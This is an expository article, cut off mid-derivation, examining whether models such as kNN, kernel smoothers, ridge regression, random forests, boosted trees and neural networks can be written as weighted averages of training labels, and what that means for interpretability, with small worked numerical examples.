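# Do All Machine Learning Models Reduce to Weighted Nearest-Neighbour Averaging, and Would That Make Them Interpretable?

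## The claim, and what would make it more than trivial

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from training examples, which are inputs whose outcomes are already known. The known outcome is called the example's label. The trained model then predicts the label of a new input, called the query. For example, a model of house prices might learn from ten thousand past sales, where each input lists a house's floor area, street and year of building, and each label is the sale price. It could then predict the price of a house that has never been on the market.

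Methods differ greatly in how they get from the examples to a prediction. Linear regression fits a line and can then discard the examples. A neural network adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell simply by reading them why it predicted a particular price for a house. Nearest-neighbour prediction is much easier to follow because it finds the most similar houses among past sales and averages their prices. Statisticians have long known that the predictions of some other methods, including linear regression, are also weighted sums of training labels. More recently, several researchers have argued that this is true of nearly every model in use, including neural networks. If they are right, perhaps one could explain any prediction by pointing to past cases.

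### Nearest neighbours and kernel smoothers

The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) needs a set of training examples, a way of measuring distance between inputs, and a whole number k. For a query $x$ it finds the k training inputs closest to $x$ and averages their labels:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} y_i$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the k nearest examples and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. A very small data set will serve for all the worked examples that follow. It has three training inputs, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1 and 2, and the query is 3. With k = 1, the nearest input is 2 and the prediction is 2. With k = 2, the method averages the labels 1 and 2 and predicts 1.5. With k = 3 it predicts 1, the mean of all the labels, and would do so for any other query too. (Most people would continue the pattern and say 3. None of these versions does.)

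Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, from the early 11th century, where it explains how people recognise what they see. Fix and Hodges formalised it in a 1951 technical report. In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that, as the training set grows, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour leads to at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. That rule reproduces its own training data perfectly, since every training input is its own nearest neighbour. Shalizi (2024) points out in *Nearest Neighbor Methods in Statistics and Data Mining* that a method can therefore memorise all its examples and still predict new cases well, and that people should have been less surprised when neural networks did the same.

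kNN gives the k-th neighbour as much say as the first, and the next one none at all. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed something smoother. Take a kernel $K(x,x_i)$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are and is never negative, and use the scores as weights:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}$$

The kernel smoother divides each score by the total, so the weights add up to one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K=\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs and the bandwidth $h$ sets how fast similarity falls off. With bandwidth 1, the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 lie at distances 3, 2 and 1 from the query and score about 0.011, 0.135 and 0.607. Dividing by their total, 0.753, gives weights of about 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81 and a prediction of about 1.79. A narrower bandwidth moves the prediction towards 2, the one-neighbour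 answer, and a wider one moves it towards 1, the overall mean.

kNN is itself a kernel smoother, with a kernel that equals 1 for the k nearest examples and 0 for the rest, as Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, note. They add that such a kernel depends heavily on the data: whether two inputs count as neighbours depends on where all the other training inputs happen to lie.

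Nearest-neighbour methods attract people who want explanations because each prediction comes with the examples used to make it. Chen and Shah describe how a practitioner can use these examples. When predictions go wrong, she can look at the neighbours behind them and see why their labels were misleading, which often suggests a better distance measure. She can also see which examples produced the correct predictions.

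### Why the bare claim is trivial

Suppose someone announces that a complicated model $f$ is "really" a weighted sum of training labels. Without restrictions on the weights this is true of every model, and it is also worthless. Set

$$w_i=\frac{f(x)\,y_i}{\sum_j y_j^2}$$

and add up $w_i y_i$. The sum of squares cancels and $f(x)$ is left. The only proviso is that at least one label differs from zero. On the three-point data the squared labels sum to 5, so a model that predicts 100 for the query gets the weights 0, 20 and 40, and indeed 20 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 100. The weights aren't even unique. The example with label 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so it can carry any weight one likes.

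Requiring a genuine average, with non-negative weights that sum to one, does not help much, because any prediction between the smallest and largest training labels is a weighted average of those two. For example, if a random number generator outputs 1.4 without using the query, that number is still a weighted average of the training labels 0 and 2, with weights 0.3 and 0.7.

Calculating the weights in either construction requires knowing the prediction first, so the weights cannot explain where that prediction came from or help predict the next one.

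### Three conditions that add content

The rewriting starts to carry information when the weights have to meet conditions that kNN meets and an arbitrary model need not:

1. Averaging: the weights are non-negative and sum to one.
2. Label-free weights: the weights come from the inputs alone, without the labels.
3. Locality: most of the weight sits on a few examples that resemble the query.

The first two go back at least to Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), which studies when weighted averages of labels converge to the right answer. Stone's weights depend only on the query and the training inputs, and he reserved the name "probability weight function" for weights that are also non-negative and sum to one.

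The table gives the weights that several rules assign for the query 3.

| Rule | Weight of input 0 | Weight of input 1 | Weight of input 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two neighbours | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| Mean of all labels | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Least-squares line | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3 |
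| Trivial recipe, aimed at 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

An average cannot fall outside the range of the labels, so no choice of k, kernel or bandwidth can produce 3 by averaging 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares line can predict 3 because one of its weights is negative, so raising the label of input 0 lowers the prediction at input 3. That is reasonable behaviour for a line, which tilts, but it is hard to describe as prediction by analogy with a similar case. Requiring the weights to sum to one guarantees that adding 10 to every label adds 10 to the prediction. The trivial recipe's weights sum to 1.8, so with labels 10, 11 and 12 they give 21 instead of the desired 13.

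Requiring that the weights not depend on the labels rules out both trivial constructions, since each uses the labels to set its weights. It also makes the weights unique, because an example's weight must equal the prediction the method gives when rerun with that example's label set to 1 and all the others set to 0. Statisticians call such a predictor a linear smoother, and its weights can be positive or negative. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) defines linearity by this same condition.

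When the condition holds, we can forecast exactly how changes in the labels affect the model's prediction. Raising the label of input 2 by one raises the kernel smoother's prediction by 0.81, to about 2.60. If the labels have independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, which is about 0.68 $\sigma^2$ here.

In a decision tree, the weights depend on the labels as well as the inputs. Take a tree with a single split, which divides the inputs at the threshold that makes the labels on each side as alike as possible, then predicts the average label on the query's side. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the query is 3. If the labels are 0, 0 and 2, the tree splits between 1 and 2, and input 2 gets all the weight. If the labels are 0, 2 and 2, it splits between 0 and 1, and inputs 1 and 2 get half each. Curth and colleagues therefore class trees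 as smoothers, though usually not linear ones, and warn that the textbook formulas for variance and for the influence of single examples don't apply to them directly.

(A purist could object that kNN itself often fails here. Practitioners commonly pick k by checking which value best predicts labels they have held back, and that lets the labels in. But they enter through one number, which is a much smaller breach than a tree whose every split depends on them.)

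Locality excludes the overall mean, which meets the other two conditions but ignores the query. It also excludes straight-line fits. Shalizi (2011) wrote out the least-squares weights in the lecture notes *Regression* and found that an example's weight depends on its distance from the centre of the data rather than from the query. With the three points, the line gives every example a weight of one third for the query 1, even though one of them sits exactly there. For the query 1.5, it gives the inputs 1 and 2 weights of 0.33 and 0.58, even though they are equally far away.

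Stone's theorem makes locality precise in the limit of unlimited data. The lecture notes *Stone's Consistency Theorem* state that a weighted average of labels approaches the best possible classifier, whatever the distribution of the data, if the total weight outside any fixed distance from the query and the largest single weight both shrink to zero, and a technical bound also holds. kNN meets these conditions when k grows without limit but k divided by the number of examples goes to zero.

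For a data set of fixed size there is no such sharp line, so locality is a matter of degree. It still matters to a person reading the weights, who can look through five neighbours but hardly through a million examples with a millionth of the weight each. Locality is also the only one of the three conditions that needs a measure of similarity fixed in advance. Otherwise, anyone could call the heavily weighted examples "similar" because of their weight, which would make the condition true by definition.

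### What people claim

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes the boldest claim. It argues that any model trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the error, is approximately a kernel machine, and that knowing this "greatly ameliorates" the lack of interpretability of deep networks. Unlike a kernel smoother, a kernel machine need not produce an average. It adds up a coefficient times a kernel score for each training example, plus a constant.

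*Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) applies the claim to economic forecasting. It holds that any machine learning model can be interpreted in terms of similar past cases, even if it wasn't designed that way.

Others have restated this claim with varying scope. *LGB+* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model, credits Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors with showing it for the "vast majority" of machine learning predictions. Potjagailo (2026), in *Discussion of “Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts”*, writes that "any prediction can be written as a weighted sum of training observations". Taken literally, this is the trivial claim described above. It becomes more than trivial with the specific formula she gives, which builds the weights from similarities between inputs.

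### Formal and practical equivalence

Two descriptions of a model are formally equivalent if they give the same prediction for every query. This is an algebraic fact and does not settle whether one could use the second description in place of the first. To be practically equivalent, the second must also need similar computing resources, be obtainable without first training the original model, and respond the same way when the data change.

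Formally equivalent descriptions of a model can require very different amounts of storage and computation. A fitted line can be stored as two numbers, but computing the same line as a weighted sum requires every training example. Domingos considers it an advantage of neural networks that their storage and running time do not grow with the number of examples. A literal lookup over the training set would lose this advantage.

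The requirement not to train the original model first is harder to meet for networks. In slides for the European Central Bank, also titled *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) recover a network's example weights from the features in its last hidden layer, which exist only after training. The similarity in Domingos's theorem also depends on the path the parameters took during training, so neither approach provides a way to predict what a network will do before training it.

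If the example at input 2 is deleted, the kernel smoother's prediction for the query 3 drops from 1.79 to 0.92. One can get that number from the old weights by removing the deleted example's weight and rescaling the other two to sum to one. The same calculation fails for the least-squares line. It gives −1, but a line through the two remaining points still predicts 3, as the original line did. The removal effect, the change in the prediction after retraining without the example, is therefore zero, even though input 2 had the largest weight, 1.33, and supplied 2.67 of the original prediction. The weights described the original fit exactly, but someone who read them as a measure of how much the prediction depended on having that example would have been badly wrong.

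### Where the similarity comes from

Rewriting a model as a weighted average may only move what is hard to understand from the model into the similarity measure, and algebra can't settle whether it does. In ordinary kernel methods, someone chooses the kernel beforehand. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's theorem, says a Gaussian kernel machine is interpretable because the kernel directly defines what counts as close and the closest examples are the ones responsible for the response. When the kernel comes from a trained network, nobody has chosen it. Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors describe their weights as measuring proximity "as perceived by the machine learning model", which is candid but leaves open what the model treats as close and why. Shalizi (2023), in the notebook *“Attention”, “Transformers”, in Neural Network “Large Language Models”*, sketches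 a language model as a search for similar passages in the training text. He lists the same difficulty among the problems with his sketch, since it doesn't settle what "similar" means, operationally, for passages of text.

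## Exact identities for regression, trees, forests and boosting

A few lines of algebra are enough to write the predictions of several widely used methods exactly as weighted sums of training labels. However, the weights often behave quite differently from those of kNN.

### Linear and ridge regression

Linear regression gives each feature of the input a coefficient, such as so many euros per square metre. Put the training inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the labels in a column $y$. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. With $\lambda=0$ it becomes ordinary least squares. For a query whose features form the row $x$, the textbook formula predicts

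$$\hat f(x)=x\hat\beta=x(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'y$$

where $X'$ is $X$ with its rows and columns swapped and $I$ is the identity matrix. The labels appear only once, at the far right. Everything to their left multiplies out to a row of numbers, one per training example, that depends on the inputs alone. Those numbers are the example weights.

A second formula gives the same weights in terms of similarities. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

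$$X'(XX'+\lambda I)=(X'X+\lambda I)X'$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, both brackets have inverses. Multiplying by one inverse on the left and the other on the right gives $(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'=X'(XX'+\lambda I)^{-1}$, and so

$$\hat f(x)=xX'(XX'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $xX'$ lists the dot products of the query with each training input, and $XX'$ holds the dot products of the training inputs with one another. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the first formula correlation-based and the second proximity-based, and point out that moving between them requires no extra assumption. The first inverts a matrix with one row per feature and the second inverts a matrix with one row per example, so the second takes less computation when there are more features than examples. With no penalty, $XX'$ usually has no inverse, so the second formula uses a generalised inverse instead.

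To fit a straight line to the three-point data, we give each input two features, a constant 1 for the intercept and the input itself. The query 3 becomes $x=(1,3)$, and $x(X'X)^{-1}$ equals $(-2/3,\,1)$. The weight of a training input $x_i$ is $-2/3+x_i$, which gives −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The prediction is 1/3 × 1 + 4/3 × 2 = 3.

The negative weight comes from the slope. A least-squares line predicts the mean label plus the slope times the query's distance from the centre of the data. Here the slope is half the difference between the last label and the first, and the query lies 2 units from the centre, so the prediction is the mean plus the last label minus the first. The mean gives each label a weight of 1/3, and the slope term adds 1 to the last label's weight and subtracts 1 from the first's. A slope is always a difference between labels, so it counts some of them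 negatively, which lets the line predict values outside the range of the labels. Negative weights also occur inside the range of the data. At the query 2, where a training example sits, the weights are −0.17, 0.33 and 0.83.

A ridge penalty on the slope pulls the weights together. With $\lambda=1$ they become −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the prediction falls to 2.33. With $\lambda=4$ they are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. None is negative, so the prediction at this query is a genuine average. At the query 10, getting an average would require $\lambda=25$.

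A dot product can grow as the query moves away from a training example, so "proximity" is a loose name for it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues work out the case of a single training example with no penalty and no constant, where the weight is the cosine of the angle between the query and the example, multiplied by the ratio of the query's length to the example's. An exact copy of the example gets weight 1, and its mirror image gets −1. A query in the same direction but twice as far from the origin gets weight 2, although it is farther from the example than the copy is. They interpret a weight above one as a mixture of proximity and extrapolation, but the score measures agreement in direction, and a reader who takes it for closeness will misread the weights.

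### Replacing the dot product with a kernel

Kernel ridge regression replaces the dot product with another kernel. The weights are $k(x)(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $k(x)$ is the row of kernel scores between the query and the training inputs, and $K$ is the matrix of scores among the training inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, nearby inputs do score higher than distant ones.

The prediction is still not an average. On the three points, with bandwidth 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the weights for the query 3 are 0.10, −0.33 and 0.72, and the prediction is 1.11. With the same kernel, the kernel smoother gave weights of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81 and predicted 1.79. The smoother uses only the similarity of each example to the query. Kernel ridge regression also uses the inverse of $K+\lambda I$, which corrects for how similar the examples are to each other. Inputs 1 and 2 overlap heavily, and the correction makes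 the weight on input 1 negative.

The kernel ridge weights also add up to only 0.49. Far from the data all the scores vanish, so at the query 10 the prediction is practically zero, while the smoother would still copy the nearest label and predict 2. (People often subtract the mean label before fitting, and then the prediction falls back to the mean instead.)

### The representer theorem

A much more general theorem covers kernel ridge regression as one case. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the original version in 1971, for squared error with a squared penalty. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to a large family of learning methods. Their version assumes the following:

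- The kernel is positive definite, which means that it behaves like a dot product between inputs after some transformation, possibly into infinitely many dimensions. Every such kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm $\|f\|$, which measures the size of a function in that space.
- The cost of errors depends on the function $f$ only through its values at the training inputs. It is otherwise arbitrary.
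- The method adds a penalty $g(\|f\|)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing.

Any function in the space that minimises the cost plus the penalty then has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The proof splits any candidate function into a combination of the kernels centred on the training inputs and a remainder at right angles to all of them. In this space, a function's value at a training input equals its dot product with the kernel centred there, so the remainder is zero at every training input and cannot reduce the loss. A nonzero remainder would still increase the norm, and with it the penalty, so a minimiser has no remainder.

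The theorem does not guarantee a unique minimiser. A second version allows some unpenalised functions. If the only unpenalised function is a constant, the result is a kernel machine, the form in Domingos's claim. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin, have this form.

Not all of these methods average training labels, and the theorem does not imply that they do. Its coefficient $\alpha_i$ multiplies a similarity score and already depends on the labels, whereas an example weight multiplies a label. For squared error, $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, so one can factor out the labels and recover the weights. In the Gaussian example, the coefficients are −0.24, 0.04 and 1.83, while the weights are 0.10, −0.33 and 0.72, so the first two coefficients have the opposite sign from their weights.

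This is because each coefficient in kernel ridge regression equals the example's residual, its label minus the fitted value, divided by $\lambda$. The curve passes almost exactly through the middle example, so that example's coefficient is close to zero, even though raising its label by one would lower the prediction at 3 by a third.

For most other costs, the labels can't be separated out in this way. Schölkopf and colleagues also apply the theorem to kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a data set. This method uses no labels, yet its solution is still a sum over the training examples.

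### Trees and forests

A full-sized regression tree makes many splits, each a yes-or-no question about one feature, such as whether the floor area is below 80 square metres. The prediction is again the average label in the query's group, or leaf. If the leaf holds four examples, each gets weight 1/4 and all others get zero.

A random forest grows hundreds of such trees and averages their predictions. To make the trees differ, the procedure gives each one a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest's weights are

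$$w_i(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_i(t)\,\mathbf 1[i\text{ shares the query's leaf in tree }t]}{n_t(x)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $c_i(t)$ is the number of times example $i$ occurs in the sample for tree $t$, and $n_t(x)$ is the number of sampled examples in the query's leaf, counting repeats. Each tree's weights are non-negative and sum to one. The same is then true of the forest's weights, so its predictions stay within the range of the training labels.

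A small forest for the three-point data has two trees, each with one split and trained on all three examples. With labels 0, 1 and 2, splitting after input 0 and splitting after input 1 reduce the error equally, so we can assume that each tree uses a different split. For the query 3, the first tree averages the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and predicts 1.5. The second tree uses only the label of input 2 and predicts 2. Averaging the two trees gives the examples weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the forest predicts 1.75.

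If the label of input 1 rose from 1 to 1.2 and the weights stayed fixed, the prediction would rise to 1.8. But the change breaks the tie, and the best split for both trees is now after input 0. The retrained forest gives inputs 1 and 2 half the weight each and predicts 1.6. Raising a label with a positive weight has lowered the prediction, which can't happen with kNN. It happens here because the forest averages the labels using weights that depend on those same labels.

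(Some versions of the method choose the splits with one half of the examples and average the labels of the other half. In those forests, the weights of the second half don't depend on that half's own labels.)

### In what sense a forest uses neighbours

Lin and Jeon (2006) gave the classic account of forests as a neighbour method in *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors*. They introduced the k-potential nearest neighbour, an example that would be among the k nearest to the query under at least one reasonable distance measure. A distance measure is reasonable if an input that lies between the query and another input on every feature is never farther from the query than that other input.

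With k = 1, a sold house of 120 square metres built in 2000 is a potential nearest neighbour of a query house of 100 square metres built in 1990 if no other sold house lies between them on both area and year. A buyer who cares mostly about space and one who cares mostly about age may pick different nearest houses, but both will pick a potential nearest neighbour. *On the layered nearest neighbour estimate, the bagged nearest neighbour estimate* (Biau and Devroye, 2010) studies such neighbours and their connection to forests.

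Trees fit this definition because each question concerns one feature, so every leaf is a box. A box that contains both the query and a past sale also contains every house between them. When all trees train on the full data and no leaf holds more than k examples, a forest can therefore give weight only to k-potential nearest neighbours. The inputs alone determine which examples are candidates, though the labels influence how much weight each one gets. Lin and Jeon therefore describe forests as adaptively weighted, and study how leaf size, which corresponds to k, affects accuracy. *Random Forests for Regression as a Weighted Sum of k-Potential Nearest Neighbors* (Fernández-González, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2019) applies the same idea to regression forests.

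How much this restricts a forest depends on the number of features. With two features, most past sales have another sale between them and the query. With twenty, hardly any house lies between two others on every feature, so nearly every training example is a potential neighbour, and the labels almost entirely determine which ones the forest uses. Two examples may also share a leaf while differing enormously on features the tree never split on.

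### Getting the forest's weights right

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, also proposed measuring the similarity of two inputs by the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Using these scores as example weights does not reproduce the forest's predictions. A shared leaf counts the same whether it holds two examples or two hundred, and the scores don't account for whether a tree trained on the example being weighted.

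Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) fixed both faults in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*. Their score for a training example uses only trees whose random sample left that example out, and divides by the number of sampled examples in the leaf. Predictions from those trees alone, called out-of-bag predictions, are used to estimate how well a forest will do on new data. Rhodes and colleagues prove that the new scores are non-negative, sum to one, and exactly reproduce the forest's out-of-bag predictions when used as weights. For a new query, every tree counts as out-of-bag. Li, Rosaler and colleagues (2024), in *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities*, write out the counts for repeated examples, as in the formula above.

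Rhodes and colleagues also prove a version for classification, but it requires every leaf to contain a single class. In a forest with mixed leaves, averaging the class shares can give a different prediction from counting the trees' votes. Suppose three trees place a query in leaves that are 60%, 60% and 10% class A, with the rest class B. Two of the three trees vote for A, but the average share of A is 43%, so a weighted vote of the training examples gives B.

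Rhodes and colleagues compared the scores on 19 public data sets, training one forest for each. On held-out data, the weighted vote and the forest had the same error rate in 18 cases. In the other, a data set about cars, the rates differed by 2.3 percentage points, which they attribute to random tie-breaking. Breiman's score matched the forest much less closely on the training data. On the two-class Sonar data, the forest's out-of-bag error rate was 16.9%, and the error rate of the vote weighted by Breiman's score differed from it by 14.5 points. Maps drawn from that score showed the two classes almost cleanly separated, which made the problem look far easier than it was for the forest. An explanation of a forest based on Breiman's score would therefore have described a different, overconfident model.

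Li and colleagues call the exact weights unique, but this is true only if the trees are held fixed and the same weights must work for every possible set of labels.

Because the forest's weights are non-negative and sum to one, we can treat them as probabilities and estimate the whole distribution of the label instead of a single number. The miniature forest gives label 1 a probability of 25% and label 2 a probability of 75%. This doesn't work for the least-squares line, whose weights can be negative, and label 0 would get a probability of −67%. Li and colleagues use the forest's weights to forecast ranges of trading volume for corporate bonds, and report better prediction intervals than the original quantile regression forest gives.

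### Gradient boosting, tree by tree

Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but grows them in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. For squared error, it starts from the mean label, then repeatedly fits a small tree to the current residuals and adds a fraction $\eta$ (the learning rate) of that tree's output to the prediction.

Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, show how to track the example weights through this process. Let $L_t$ be the operation that replaces each number in a list with the average over its leaf in tree $t$. The predictions for the training examples then follow the rule

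$$\hat y_t=\hat y_{t-1}+\eta L_t(y-\hat y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the earlier predictions are already weighted sums of the labels, so that $\hat y_{t-1}=A_{t-1}y$ for some matrix of weights $A_{t-1}$. Substituting this gives

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+\eta L_t(I-A_{t-1})$$

Every entry of $A_0$ is one over the number of examples. The factor $I-A_{t-1}$ turns labels into residuals, $L_t$ averages them within leaves, and $\eta$ shrinks the result. If the trees stay fixed, each step is linear in the labels, so the final prediction is too. The weights for a new query are computed the same way, using the leaves it falls into. Geertsema and Lu call these AXIL weights.

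The following table traces the query 3 on the three-point data, with $\eta=0.5$ and one split per tree. The first split is again a tie, broken here in favour of the split after input 1.

| Step | Training inputs in the query's leaf | Weight of input 0 | Weight of input 1 | Weight of input 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| After tree 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
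| After tree 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| After tree 3 | 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.78 |

Input 0 ends with a negative weight even though every tree in the sequence takes plain averages. The third tree averages the residuals of inputs 1 and 2, and each residual is a label minus an earlier prediction. The earlier prediction for input 1 gave the label of input 0 a weight of 0.27, so subtracting that prediction counts the label negatively. Like the straight line, boosted trees can therefore predict outside the range of the labels.

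The weights for any one prediction still sum to one. When every tree uses all the training examples, the weights that one example receives across all the training predictions also sum to one. By this measure every example has the same total influence, so the AXIL weights can show which examples matter for a particular prediction, but adding them up won't identify the most important examples overall.

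Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu had already proved in 2003 that boosting is a linear smoother when it uses squared error and linear building blocks. Geertsema and Lu's main addition is an efficient way to compute the weights. The full weight matrix for a million examples would take up 8 terabytes. Their method goes through the trees in reverse order and finds the weights for one prediction without building that matrix, with work proportional to the number of trees times the number of examples. For a model with 100 trees and a million training examples, it computed the weights behind ten predictions in 11.8 seconds. That is fast enough to explain selected predictions, but it takes far more computation than making them, which only requires following the query down each tree.

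They also tested whether the weights predict the effect of changing a label. On 20 data sets, they raised randomly chosen training labels by one standard deviation and kept the trees frozen. The AXIL weights matched the changes in the predictions perfectly, as they must by construction. The poor results of two existing scores for boosted trees are more informative. BoostIn, which adds up gradient information over the training steps, had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the true changes. TREX, which fits a kernel model to imitate the boosted trees, reached about 0.67. Keeping the trees frozen is a strong condition, because someone who corrects a wrong house price will normally retrain the model, and the splits can then move, as they did in the miniature forest. Geertsema and Lu warn that the weights do not measure the effect of retraining or of leaving an example out.

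The identity holds for squared error, including when a ridge-type penalty shrinks the leaf averages. It fails for absolute error, Huber loss and quantile loss because their corrections depend on non-linear functions of the residuals, such as whether each residual is positive or negative. It also fails with a lasso-type penalty on the leaves, because the penalty sets small leaf values to exactly zero.

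*LGB+* extends the weight calculation to a model that alternates between blocks of trees and small linear corrections that each use one feature. The model's weights split into a tree part and a linear part, so an analyst can see how much each contributes to the resemblance to a past case.

### Sigmoid outputs

Many classifiers, including boosted ones and logistic regression, compute a score and pass it through the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Trees and forests that report the share of positive labels in a leaf don't need it, and their probabilities have the same kind of weights as before.

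Boosted classifiers trained with log-loss, the usual measure of error for probabilities, start from the log-odds of the positive class, which cannot be written as a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. With three examples, the log-odds are −0.69 if one label is positive and +0.69 if two are. Each example would need the same weight $c$, because it makes no difference which example is positive. But then $c$ would have to equal −0.69 while $2c$ equalled +0.69. Geertsema and Lu prove this for any training set of at least three examples with both classes present. Later trees could restore linearity only by exactly cancelling the nonlinearity in the starting value.

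Logistic regression with a ridge penalty satisfies the representer theorem, so its score is a sum over training examples. Each coefficient is proportional to the example's label minus its predicted probability, which depends on all the labels. The sigmoid then makes the contributions hard to interpret. If two examples each add 2 to a score that starts at zero, the first raises the probability from 50% to 88% and the second only from 88% to 98%, so the credit each gets depends on which is added first. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues handle models with a sigmoid output by fitting an auxiliary logistic regression in kernel form. This gives each example a contribution, but not a unique share of the final probability.

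For differentiable models, Geertsema and Lu suggest using the derivative of the prediction with respect to each training label. In a linear smoother, this derivative is exactly the example's weight. In other models, it estimates how a small change in the label would affect the prediction, but multiplying each label by its derivative and summing the results generally does not give the prediction. Geertsema and Lu leave open how accurate these estimates are.

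### The lasso

The lasso differs from ridge regression only in its penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. As a result, the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero and can't be written with label-free weights.

On the three points, the lasso minimises half the squared error plus the absolute value of the slope, with the constant unpenalised. Its slope is 0.5, against 1 for least squares, and it predicts 2 for the query 3. If its weights did not depend on the labels, halving every label, to 0, 0.5 and 1, would halve that prediction to 1. Instead, the lasso sets the slope to zero and predicts the mean, 0.5.

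We can still find weights for the lasso if the selected features and the sign of each coefficient stay fixed. For the original labels, the lasso's prediction is the least-squares weighted sum of the labels, with weights −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, minus 1. The 1 comes from the penalty and isn't tied to any training example. The representer theorem doesn't help either, because the lasso's penalty isn't a function of the norm that the theorem uses.

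Boosting offers a workaround because it can approximate the lasso. *LGB+* cites a 2004 result by Bradley Efron and colleagues that many small linear corrections, each using the feature most correlated with the current residuals, give this approximation. Each correction is linear in the labels once its feature is fixed. The approximate lasso therefore has example weights in the same limited sense as boosted trees, because the weights are exact for a fixed sequence of choices but those choices depend on the labels.

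### Scoring the methods

The table below scores each method on averaging, label-free weights and locality, assuming that tuning values such as k or the penalty were fixed before looking at the labels. Only kNN and the kernel smoother meet all three conditions. Forests average, but their weights depend on the labels. Linear and ridge regression have label-free weights but do not average. A forest's weights are therefore easier to read as a set of similar cases, but of the two, only the regression weights remain valid after retraining on changed labels.

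| Method | Averaging | Label-free weights | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes, if k is small |
| Kernel smoother, Gaussian kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the bandwidth is small |
| Least squares with a constant | Sum to one, but can be negative | Yes | No |
| Ridge regression, constant unpenalised | Sum to one, but can be negative | Yes | No |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | No | Yes | Partly |
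| Support vector machine | No; coefficients only | No | Depends on the kernel |
| Regression tree | Yes | No; labels choose the splits | Within the leaf, on the features used |
| Random forest, regression | Yes | No; labels choose the splits | Mostly, if leaves are small |
| Boosted trees, squared error | Sum to one, but can be negative | No; labels choose the splits | Partly |
| Boosted trees, log-loss | No fixed weights in general | No | Not defined without weights |
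| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | No; coefficients only | No | No |
| Lasso | Weights plus a leftover constant | No; labels choose the features | No |

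## Theorems about neural networks trained by gradient descent

Unlike ridge regression, a neural network has no closed formula for its parameters that one could rearrange. Training produces the parameters through many small adjustments. Each adjustment responds to errors on training examples, so one can keep a running total of how much each example has moved a given prediction. Domingos's theorem expresses that total as an equation.

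### Gradient descent and the proof

Write $f(x;w)$ for the network's output on the input $x$, where $w$ is the list of parameters. Training begins from some starting values, usually random. It measures the loss $L$, which adds up an error $\ell$ for every training example, and works out the gradient $\nabla L$, which gives the slope of the loss in each parameter. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step downhill, and repeats:

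$$w_{s+1}=w_s-\epsilon\,\nabla L(w_s)$$

The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.

Domingos lets the learning rate shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows, so that the staircase of parameter values becomes a smooth curve. With $t$ for training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), each parameter $w_j$ follows

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

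As the parameters move, the prediction for the query $x$ moves too. The chain rule adds up the effects of all the parameters:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{dw_j}{dt}=-\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

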